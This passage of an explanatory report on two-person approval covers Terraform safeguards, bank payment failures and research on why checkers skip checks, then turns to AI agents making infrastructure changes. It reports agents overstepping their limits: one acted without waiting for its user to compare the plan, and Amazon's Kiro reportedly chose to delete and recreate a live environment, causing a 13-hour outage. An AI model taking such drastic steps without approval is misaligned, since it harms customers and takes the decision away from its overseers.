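Deletion protection makes the system refuse to delete a particular object. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting rejects any plan to destroy the resource it is set on. It would have blocked the replacement of the customer database in the labelling example, and probably the command at DataTalks.Club. But the setting is part of the resource's entry in the text files. If the engineer removes the wrong database's entry, she removes its protection too, and Terraform will delete the database. A reply to nurhun in *Prevent_destroy with apply* recommends protection in an outside system, such as the cloud provider's own setting. An administrator can still switch that off, so the company may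 want a second person to approve that change.

A cap limits how much one run can delete. octoDNS, a tool for managing internet domain records, rejects a plan if the percentage of updates or deletions exceeds a threshold, unless someone forces it through. A cap like this could have stopped Atlassian's script, but it would not catch the deletion of the customer database, which is one resource in 200, or 0.5%.

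Policy rules can weigh a change by the type of resource it affects. A tutorial for Open Policy Agent, a program that tests data against written rules, scores a plan by its "blast radius", meaning how much damage it could do. Deleting a server adds 10 points, and creating or modifying one adds 1. For a group of servers that grows and shrinks automatically, deletion adds 100 points, creation 10 and modification 1. A plan passes if it scores below 30 and doesn't change access permissions, so a plan that creates one server and three groups fails with a score of 31. The tutorial suggests using such rules to approve routine changes automatically, which would leave reviewers more time for the rest.

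The sample policy scores only the resource types it lists, and databases aren't among them. A plan that only replaced the customer database would score zero and pass, while one that labelled 30 servers would fail. The rule on access permissions also seems faulty, because it matches only the exact type `aws_iam`, and the real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. This is only a teaching example, but a company that copied it would have a dangerous gap. It is safer to have a person review any resource type the policy doesn't recognise.

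Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, publishes a sample rule that sends every update and deletion to a human for review. Under this rule, the reviewer in the labelling example would still have to check all 200 resources. Another of its rules, which warns when a plan contains more than 50 changes, is more useful here because it might prompt the engineer to split the plan. The encryption change would then have its own plan, ending "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", which is much harder to overlook.

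### What remains for the human

A program can report that a plan replaces a database, but it usually can't tell whether the replacement is intended. Replacing a test database of made-up customers may be fine. The reviewer has to compare the plan's effect with the purpose of the change, which is easier if the author writes down the expected effect before running the plan. If the author had written "Labels on 200 resources, nothing created or destroyed", the last line of the plan would have exposed the encryption problem. Grigorev was alarmed by a hundred new resources because he had such an expectation in mind, but the agent didn't wait for him to compare it with the plan.

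For each deletion, the reviewer should find out what the object contains and who still uses it. Unless someone has recorded the connection in Terraform, the plan won't show, for example, that a billing program still reads from the old database. The reviewer should also ask when someone last restored a backup and whether that backup would survive the deletion.

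## How did two-person approval fail in bank payments?

In the best-documented failure of payment approval, three people at Citibank approved a transfer without seeing how much money would leave the bank, whereas the reviewer of an infrastructure plan can read a list of the planned changes. In other payment cases, the second approver was an alleged accomplice, was a thief using a stolen login, or failed to notice an absurd amount.

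### Makers, checkers and six eyes

In a maker-checker system, one employee (the maker) enters a payment from the customer's instructions. The payment waits in a queue until a second employee (the checker) compares it with the instructions and either releases it or sends it back. Some banks also make the checker retype the amount without seeing the maker's figure. Retyping catches most typing errors, because two people seldom make the same one.

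Bankers call two-person approval the four-eyes principle. A six-eye procedure adds a third person, often more senior, who gives final approval. If each of the three people missed 30% of errors independently of the others, 2.7% of errors would get past all of them.

### Citibank repays Revlon's loan

Citibank administered a large loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the resulting lawsuit, set out in his February 2021 opinion what happened instead:

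1. Revlon was moving some of its lenders out of the loan. The easiest way to record this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Everyone would then receive their interest, but staff had to divert the principal (the borrowed sum itself) to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps money inside the bank.
2. The maker, a contractor in India, opened a menu that let him override where each part of the payment would go. The manual said to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". He filled in only "principal".
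3. The checker, another contractor, also believed that this was enough. He emailed the final approver and noted that the principal was set to go to the wash account.
4. The approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware, shared the belief. He replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."
5. When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube warned him that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning gave no amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, he had no reason to stop, and he clicked "yes".

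Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

None of the three was obviously careless. Each considered where the principal would go and reached the same wrong conclusion. Anyone who believed that the "principal" field was enough would have missed this error every time, so the 2.7% calculation doesn't apply, and a fourth approver with the same belief wouldn't have helped. Someone who read the manual might have caught the mistake, as might almost anyone who saw the $900 million total next to the expected $7.8 million.

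The maker noticed the discrepancy the next morning, during a routine review of the previous day's transactions. Even then, the approver first attributed it to a failure of the wash account setting.

Citibank asked for its money back. Lenders returned about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but a group of investment managers kept more than $500 million. Furman ruled that they were entitled to it. Under New York law, a creditor can sometimes keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if it didn't know about the mistake. According to Lincoln Daily News, the managers argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed and had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would err so badly.

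Citibank had also sent the lenders notices about the interest payment, but these didn't make the mistake clear enough for it to win its case. Lowenstein Sandler (2021), another law firm, notes that Furman contrasted the rigorous check on Citibank's wire transfers with the weak controls on notices telling lenders what a payment was for.

In *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated Furman's judgment. The loan was not due for another three years, so the managers couldn't rely on the rule about genuine debts. They also had enough reason for suspicion that they should have asked about the payment. Three approvers had missed the mistake, but in the court's view, quoted in Haynes Boone's *The Return of Normalcy in Revlon Case*, "reasonable inquiry would have revealed the payment was made in error".

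### $81 trillion instead of $280

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a syndicated Financial Times report, traces the error to four small payments to a customer's account in Brazil. A screen for possible sanctions violations had blocked the payments in March, and they remained stuck after staff cleared them.

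Citi's technology team told an employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used backup screen. Its amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted but didn't. A second official, whose job was to check the entry, missed the error, and Citi processed the payment the next morning. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the entry within hours, and no money left the bank.

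Inattention is the most likely explanation, because a checker needs no special knowledge to see that $81 trillion is wrong. But the report doesn't describe what the second official saw, and the amount would have been easier to misread if the backup screen displayed it as a long row of digits without commas. Retyping the amount would probably have caught the error, and so would an automatic block on any payment larger than the bank's total assets.

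### Seven hundred warnings

A trader at Citi's London business made a similar mistake in May 2022. The trader needed to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order got through:

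- The trader checked the total on a screen that should have multiplied the number of units by their price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected.
- A box then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them with one click, and did.
- Limits that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion of the order. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

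None of these steps required a colleague's consent, but two teams were supposed to monitor orders as they went through. One was covering for absent colleagues and didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other saw only eight of the alerts it should have seen because its system filtered out the rest, and it raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. By then Citi had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares briefly fell by about 4%.

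The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, describes an earlier case in which a monitoring team lacked vital information. In May 2018 a client wanted Citi to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both as too large. The monitoring team didn't know the orders belonged together. It resubmitted part of the purchase but didn't see the rejected sale until after the auction closed. The purchase pushed up the share price, and Citi lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

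Both regulators put much of the blame for the 2022 error on the lack of a limit on an order's total value. Citi's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and that limit would have cancelled the whole order. The London desk got a $4 billion limit eleven days after the error. The regulators fined Citi a total of £61.6 million.

In all three Citi errors, the person who found the mistake was looking at a different record from the one that had misled the people who let it through. The maker of the Revlon payment was reviewing the previous day's transactions, the third employee in the $81 trillion case was looking at account balances, and the trader saw an unexpected and rapidly growing figure in a separate risk system. Two of the three had made the mistake themselves. Three cases are too few to generalise from, but in these, new information helped more than having another person check the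 same screen.

### Two officials at Punjab National Bank

In January 2018 Punjab National Bank, majority-owned by the Indian government, reported that companies belonging to the jeweller Nirav Modi had defrauded it with the help of its own staff. *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2021), Westminster Magistrates' Court's ruling on his extradition from Britain, sets out the allegations.

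The alleged fraud used letters of undertaking, guarantees that let a bank's customer borrow from a foreign bank. Two officials, Gokulnath Shetty and Manoj Hanumant Kharat, allegedly issued these letters without credit checks and without recording them in the bank's main ledger. The bank first reported eight letters worth about $44 million, but within a month it had found 150, worth about $1 billion.

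The procedure formally had more than one step. In charges about a related set of letters, quoted in The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017*, investigators name Kharat as both "maker and verifier" of ten letters issued on one day, and Shetty as their authoriser. Two people, who were allegedly working together, therefore filled three roles. Approval may not even have required two people. The Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reports that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level password without authority and shared it with others, including directors of Modi's companies. The password was for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. If this is true, the customer may have been able to approve its own guarantees.

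Daily Excelsior's *Fresh CBI charge sheet against retired PNB official* reports allegations that Shetty also spent seven years in the same post, with more access than his rank justified. The fraud came to light after he retired, when Modi's companies asked for new letters and the staff now in charge wanted cash as security. The companies objected that they had never had to provide any before, but the staff could find no record of the earlier letters.

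The bank could have discovered this years earlier by comparing its outgoing SWIFT messages with its ledger. According to Firstpost, investigators allege that in 2016 the bank assured India's central bank that it sent such messages only after recording them in its ledger. A program that enforced that order would have blocked the letters, however many officials approved them, unless the officials also falsified the ledger.

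The British court decided only whether there was enough evidence to convict Modi, not whether he was guilty. He was still fighting extradition in March 2026, when judges in London refused to reopen his appeal, according to 3 Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026).

### Valid logins at Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent 35 payment orders totaling about $951 million over SWIFT to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank had an account. SWIFT later told its customers that attackers in such cases obtained valid logins with authority to create, approve and submit messages. The orders looked to the New York Fed as if Bangladesh Bank's own staff had prepared and approved them.

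The thieves also tampered with the software that recorded outgoing messages and disabled the printer that made paper copies, so the bank's staff lost the records that might have alerted them. They struck just before the weekend in Bangladesh, when few people were at work.

The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. A bank handling one of them, for $20 million, questioned a misspelt name, and that money came back. The other $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines, and Bangladesh Bank has recovered only part of it. The person who questioned the spelling had no access to Bangladesh Bank's systems, so the thieves could not impersonate or silence them.

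### Four causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared misleading information | Citibank's Revlon payment | Show the total that will leave the bank beside the amount the maker expects |
| Collusion | Punjab National Bank | Rotate staff, and block any payment message without a matching ledger entry |
| Captured credentials | Bangladesh Bank | Confirm large payments through a channel the thief doesn't control |
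| Inattention | The $81 trillion credit | Make the checker retype the amount, and set limits that no employee can override alone |

The causes can overlap. The trader in 2022 ignored hundreds of warnings, which looks like inattention, but had also just seen a false figure that seemed to confirm the order. Investigators may also write "inattention" when they don't know what the checker saw or believed.

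A remedy for one cause of failure may do nothing for another. If the Revlon checker had been required to retype the maker's entries, he would probably have filled in only the "principal" field again. Colluding officials would type the same false amount twice. A third approver might help against inattention, but at Citibank the third approver shared the others' mistake.

A limit on payment size, like a cap on deletions, can stop a huge error even if no one notices it, but it would not stop a fraud made up of many ordinary-looking transactions.

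### The errors nobody hears about

Lawsuits and regulators' notices, unlike code review logs, mostly describe errors that got through. If a checker notices an extra zero and sends the payment back, people outside the bank are unlikely to hear about it. No bank appears to publish the share of errors that its checkers stop.

Citi had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report cited by The Irish Times. In a near miss, the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money, so the error had already got past any checks before processing. These figures are the closest thing to a count of failed checks, but they don't give a failure rate, because ten failures could mean that checkers stopped 990 out of 1,000 errors or 10 out of 20. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public count.

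Citi appears often here partly because its lawsuits and fines produced detailed records. Its controls may also have been worse than most. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the Financial Times that near misses above $1 billion were unusual at US banks. US regulators fined Citi $400 million in 2020 and another $136 million in 2024 over its risk management and data, according to The Business Times' *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades*.

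The published cases don't show which cause is most common either. Prosecutors investigate large frauds and publish their charges, whereas a bank can often reverse a careless entry before anyone outside notices.

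## Why do approvers approve without checking?

People tend to check less when someone else shares responsibility for the result. Laboratory experiments show this fairly well, but most of them tested students, and hardly any tested people reviewing code. The experiments help explain why approvers skip checks, but they don't measure how often approvers do so.

Suppose the engineer's colleague approves the deletion of the old customer database without finding out what still uses it. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which he feels less responsible for the deletion because the engineer is responsible too. Another is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. He may also be busy and gain nothing by holding up her work. If the engineer takes less care because she expects him to check, which is called risk compensation, more errors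 reach him and his failure to check does more damage.

### Do two people watch better than one?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 2000 on whether two people supervise an automated system better than one. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The experiment put 144 students on a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to press certain buttons. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that their instruments were always right. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, a "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons, and a "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems.

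On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, a pair would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large. But the researchers didn't record who looked at what, so the co-pilots may have been loafing or busy with their sums.

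In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues compared people who believed they were monitoring an automated process alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. Those with a supposed crewmate checked the automation significantly less often, according to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. But the study didn't compare the combined work of a pair with the work of one person, so it couldn't show whether adding a second person helped.

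Cymek and colleagues made that comparison in 2016, with 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An automated system made 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes, and participants could verify each one by opening two readings. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses, while people with a partner fully checked 85 each. Between them, the two partners fully checked 125 different diagnoses.

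The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit. If both partners had checked at the solo rate and chosen diagnoses independently, a pair would have covered about 137. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that loafing eliminated about half of the possible gain.

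Workload can't explain the drop, because both groups had the same tasks and the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Boredom alone can't explain it either. The automation never failed, yet people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. Diffusion of responsibility is also a doubtful explanation. People with partners knew they weren't solely responsible, but they didn't report significantly less motivation or a weaker sense of liability. Their effort may have fallen without their noticing, or they may not have wanted to admit it.

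People seem to check much more carefully when they expect someone to look at their individual results. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) told some participants with partners that only the team's performance would count, and led others to expect feedback on their own. Those who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so having a partner was an advantage.

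In these experiments, both people watched at the same time, whereas an approver works after the author. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the first inspector was almost always right, the second checked less and less, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. Similarly, an approver may give the least scrutiny to changes from the colleague he trusts most. This is partly reasonable, since her changes contain fewer errors, but the errors she does make are then more likely to get through.

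*Lean back or lean in?* also reports an experiment in which 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, some working alone and others after an industrial robot. Of the five defects that the robot had supposedly overlooked, the students who followed it found 3.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Yet both groups examined almost the entire surface of the boards and took their time. The students who followed the robot apparently looked at the defects without paying enough attention to recognise them. If approvers do the same, a record of how long a change was on screen won't reveal it.

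The clearest sign of diffusion of responsibility in code review comes from Meta, where an author can ask a whole team for a review instead of naming a person. Each member may then assume somebody else will do it, which psychologists call the bystander effect. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment in which Meta assigned one individual at random to changes that would otherwise have had only a team. The researchers concluded that the bystander effect occurs when an author asks only a team. They found no significant change in review times for changes that already had a named reviewer, so the new assignments didn't seem to delay other work. The experiment was about getting someone to take on a review, and it doesn't show how carefully that person read the change.

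### Checking an answer you already know

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent, or blind, check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed, or informed, check, the first nurse tells the second the answer and asks her to confirm it.

For example, a child who weighs 12 kg needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, which is 180 mg. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and prepares 315 mg. If she says "21 kilos, so 315 milligrams", her colleague may multiply 21 by 15, get 315 and agree. If the colleague reads the chart and calculates the dose herself, she gets 180 mg and the error is obvious. A blind check stops one nurse from passing her error to the other, though both could still misread the same smudged chart.

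For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

| Doses for which the hospital required a double check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
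| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An approval log would show that the nurses followed the rule very well, but the researchers found no significant link between required double checks and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, with a range of uncertainty from 35% lower to 21% higher. That range is too wide to prove that primed checks are useless, and 36 independent checks are far too few to show that independent ones work better.

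Double checks were associated with fewer errors when the hospital let nurses decide whether to do them. Nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. People may check better when they have a reason to, but nurses who choose to double-check may also be more careful in general.

Other hospital studies are mixed. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 of them and found little convincing evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only three were of good quality, and only two of those measured the effect on errors. In one, with adult patients in Finland, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. In the other, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient and were randomly assigned either a drug that required a double check or one that didn't. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong drug and a wrong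 dose. All the pairs assigned the double check noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the other pairs. Only 33% noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the other pairs. The two groups handled different drugs, so the double check may not explain all of the difference.

The simulation also showed that some junior nurses didn't correct errors made by senior ones. None of the four explanations covers this problem, because the second person may have checked properly and still let the error through.

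Most code review is primed in this sense, and so was the final approval of Citibank's Revlon payment.

### When checking doesn't pay

Nurses often blame a lack of time. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed checking as "performative at best" and as a way to get the two signatures the hospital required. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole check for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found similar reasons for skipping checks: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, no second nurse nearby and a belief that the check was unnecessary.

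Checking takes a lot of time. The double checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took 6.4 minutes each on average, or 107 hours per thousand medication doses. Under pressure, people may keep the easy parts of a check and drop the hard ones. In one study of 2,000 doses that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Similarly, an approver might read a one-line deletion carefully but not look up which programs use the database.

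Approvers also seem to gain little from checking. Suppose one deletion request in 100 is seriously wrong, and a proper check takes 40 minutes. An approver who checks them all spends about 67 hours finding one error. If he stops it, no harm occurs and few people notice. If he immediately approves all 100, 99 authors get what they wanted sooner, and he shares the blame for the faulty request. This seems a very plausible reason for rubber-stamping, but it remains untested because the hospital and laboratory studies didn't vary what checkers gained by being quick.

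### Does a safety net make authors careless?

The best-known argument for risk compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that the safety devices the US government required in new cars had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman thought that better-protected drivers drove less carefully, which cancelled the benefit and shifted some of the deaths from people in cars to pedestrians.

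Later research gives the argument less support. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested it using differences in seat-belt laws and use between US states. Wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. Risk compensation may still occur with other devices or settings, but it doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a precaution.

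Nobody appears to have measured risk compensation between code authors and approvers. A study would need to compare errors in the changes authors submit when they expect a review with errors in the changes they submit when they don't. Review could instead make authors more careful, as one manager at Microsoft believed.

Risk compensation is most dangerous when authors rely on a check that seldom takes place. At the earlier miss rates of 30% each for author and approver, an approver who examines half of the changes lets through 65% of the errors that reach him. The rule then does harm only if the author, relying on him, starts to miss more than 46% of her errors. If he examines only one change in ten, he lets through 93%, and the rule does harm once she misses more than about 32%.

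### Can more guards mean less security?

Scott Sagan made a broader version of this argument about nuclear plants in 2004. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Stanford's summary of *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* recounts, the US government rushed to deploy more guards, and experts urged Congress to add still more. Sagan argued that extra guards could make a plant less secure in three ways:

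- Common-mode error: one failure defeats several protections at once. For example, an added guard may himself be a thief who can disable the others' defences.
- Social shirking: each guard relies on the rest and becomes less vigilant.
- Overcompensation: managers feel safer and take more risks.

Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation of Sagan's in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. In a hypothetical example, this pattern appears if one guard alone notices 90% of intruders and each additional guard lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points.

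| Guards | Each guard notices | At least one notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% |
| 4 | 45% | 91% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |

Two guards who each noticed 90% of intruders would together notice 99%. Shirking takes away much of that benefit, but the pair does worse than a single guard at 90% only if each partner's rate falls below about 68%.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to assume that guards don't affect one another, and thought the problem arose almost anywhere that people assign staff to critical tasks. This doesn't mean that adding guards usually backfires. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system to which managers kept adding guards. Common-mode errors could cause the added guards to make the system less secure. Shirking mainly wasted the extra guards'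 effort, though it also made the common-mode problem worse, and overcompensation didn't make the system backfire.

*Redundancy and Reliability*, a mathematical model, shows that free-riding alone can make a larger team less reliable. The experiments with pairs suggest that this is uncommon in teams of two. Loafing reduced or cancelled the benefit of adding a second person, but didn't make pairs clearly worse than individuals. There is much less evidence about guards. In a 2017 discussion that Stanford published as CISAC's *Insider Threats*, Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had been rather theoretical and had made them realise that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

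The risk that a two-person rule will make things worse is therefore greater for account theft than for error. A second approver who makes little effort will usually still catch some errors. But if a company gives every approver a powerful account so that they can inspect changes, a thief has more of these accounts to steal.

### What makes people check?

Researchers have tested some of the usual remedies, but mostly on people monitoring machines, and others are only recommendations.

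| Remedy | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on each person's own results | Yes, in a laboratory | People with partners checked about as well as people working alone |
| Telling people they are accountable | Yes, with airline pilots | No significant effect |
| Naming one reviewer instead of a team | Yes, at Meta | Addressed the bystander effect, with no measure of how carefully people read |
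| Training about typical errors | Yes, in a laboratory | Students followed 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions instead of 3.8, but missed as many unannounced events |
| An order or prompt to verify | Yes, in a laboratory | No significant effect |
| Blind checking | Hardly | Too few real examples to judge |
| A specific question to answer | No | Unknown |
| Fewer items to check | Hardly | One survey points the other way |

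Accountability seems to work only when people feel accountable. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed it on pilots in a flight simulator, the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Being named in an approval log is probably like the accountability imposed in the simulator, since approvers know that nobody will look at their names unless something goes wrong. To give them the kind of feedback that worked in Cymek's experiments, a company would have to find out which errors they missed, for instance by planting some.

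Reminders have had mixed results. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference in Skitka's experiment. Zhao and colleagues found studies in which reminders, training and barcode systems led nurses to complete more double checks, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. More completed checks are of little use if nearly all of them are primed, meaning that the first nurse gives the second information that could influence the check.

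An approver has to see a code change to review it, but he could do part of the work blind. Before opening the pull request to delete the old database, he could read the ticket and list the objects he expects to be deleted, then compare his list with the plan. This would expose a mistaken target, but not an error in the ticket itself.

A specific question might be more likely to expose a mistaken plan. The approval form could ask "Which programs have connected to this database in the past 35 days?" and hide the author's explanation until the approver has answered, so that he can't complete the form just by agreeing with her. But if the form asks the same question every time, he may start to copy old answers. A list of questions doesn't guarantee a thorough check either. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of only one of seven double-check items.

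Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks mainly in higher-risk situations. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, which the medication-safety institute ISMP wrote in response to Koyama's review, similarly advises hospitals to use them judiciously. Selective checking makes sense if checkers are short of time, but there is some evidence against it. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. The survey relied on the units' own reports and didn't adjust this comparison for other differences between them. Units that reported frequent errors may have adopted selective checks in response, or may just be more honest about their errors. A company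 that wants to require fewer approvals should therefore measure how many errors get through before and after it does so.

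## Who is the second person when an AI agent makes the change?

Sometimes there is no second person. If an engineer tells an AI agent what to do and then approves the result, the log may list two accounts, hers and the agent's, but only one person has made a decision. GitHub prohibits this for its own agent, though it now also lets companies count an AI model's approval. Most standards that require a second approver don't make clear whether a model can be one.

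### Counting the people

Without an agent, our engineer decides to delete the old customer database and writes the change herself. With one, she types "delete the old customer database", and the agent finds the right files, edits them and opens the pull request. Someone then has to judge both whether her request is sensible and whether the agent's change does what she asked. The table shows how many people can judge each before the change goes live, assuming every approver actually looks.

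| Arrangement | People who judge the request | People who examine the change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer writes, colleague approves | 2 | 2 |
| Engineer instructs an agent, colleague approves | 2 | 1, or 2 if she reads it too |
| Engineer instructs an agent and approves its work | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer instructs an agent, another agent approves | 1 | None, or 1 if she reads it |
| Engineer instructs an agent, which acts without approval | 1 | None |
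| An automatic alert starts an agent, another agent approves | None | None |

An engineer who approves her own agent's work can catch the agent's mistakes, such as choosing to delete the current database instead of the old one. But she is unlikely to question her own request, so if the billing program still reads from the old database, she will probably approve the deletion anyway. Her approval also doesn't protect against sabotage or a stolen account, because a saboteur or thief can both instruct the agent and approve its changes.

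As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60 of 100 faulty changes come from the agent's slips and the other 40 from bad requests that it carried out faithfully. If the engineer who made the requests misses 30% of the slips and never questions her own requests, 58 faulty changes get through. A colleague who misses 30% of both kinds lets 30 through. If both of them review every change and miss slips independently, about 17 get through.

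That last figure is correct only if the engineer reads the agent's work before she passes it on. If she doesn't, only her colleague has examined the deletion.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers their spending, was interrupted in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS reportedly gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers reportedly didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

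Amazon blames the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role was broader than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that the incident affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

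The two accounts of the December interruption disagree about AI's role, but both are consistent with one engineer having had enough access to cause the damage without a colleague's consent. That access would itself have broken a two-person rule under the Air Force's definition of a violation, whichever tool the engineer used. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same error by hand. But an agent with an engineer's permissions can also choose a drastic step that the engineer didn't have in mind, and if no one has to approve that step, no one will judge it before it happens.

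Amazon says Kiro prompts the user for authorisation before it acts, unless the user configures it otherwise. The prompt helps if the engineer reads it, but it doesn't require a second person, because the engineer who assigned the task can also answer it.

After the interruption, Amazon added what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". A second approver is a sensible precaution against user error too, although The Decoder thinks the new rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that user error was the cause. As The Stack noted, Amazon didn't specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

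### The disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail website, the Financial Times reported that the company had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarizes the report, which drew on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes.

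Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

Internal documents give the newspaper's report some support but don't confirm it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned to introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. That could mean extra approvals, but could equally mean slower releases or more tests. The evidence for the sign-off rule is therefore still a press report that the company denies.

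Even if Amazon had such a rule, it might not have covered the one incident the company connects with AI. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer then made the change by hand, the log would show a human author and no AI involvement. A senior approver would have helped only if they already knew the wiki was out of date or checked whether it was.

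### What GitHub counts as an approval

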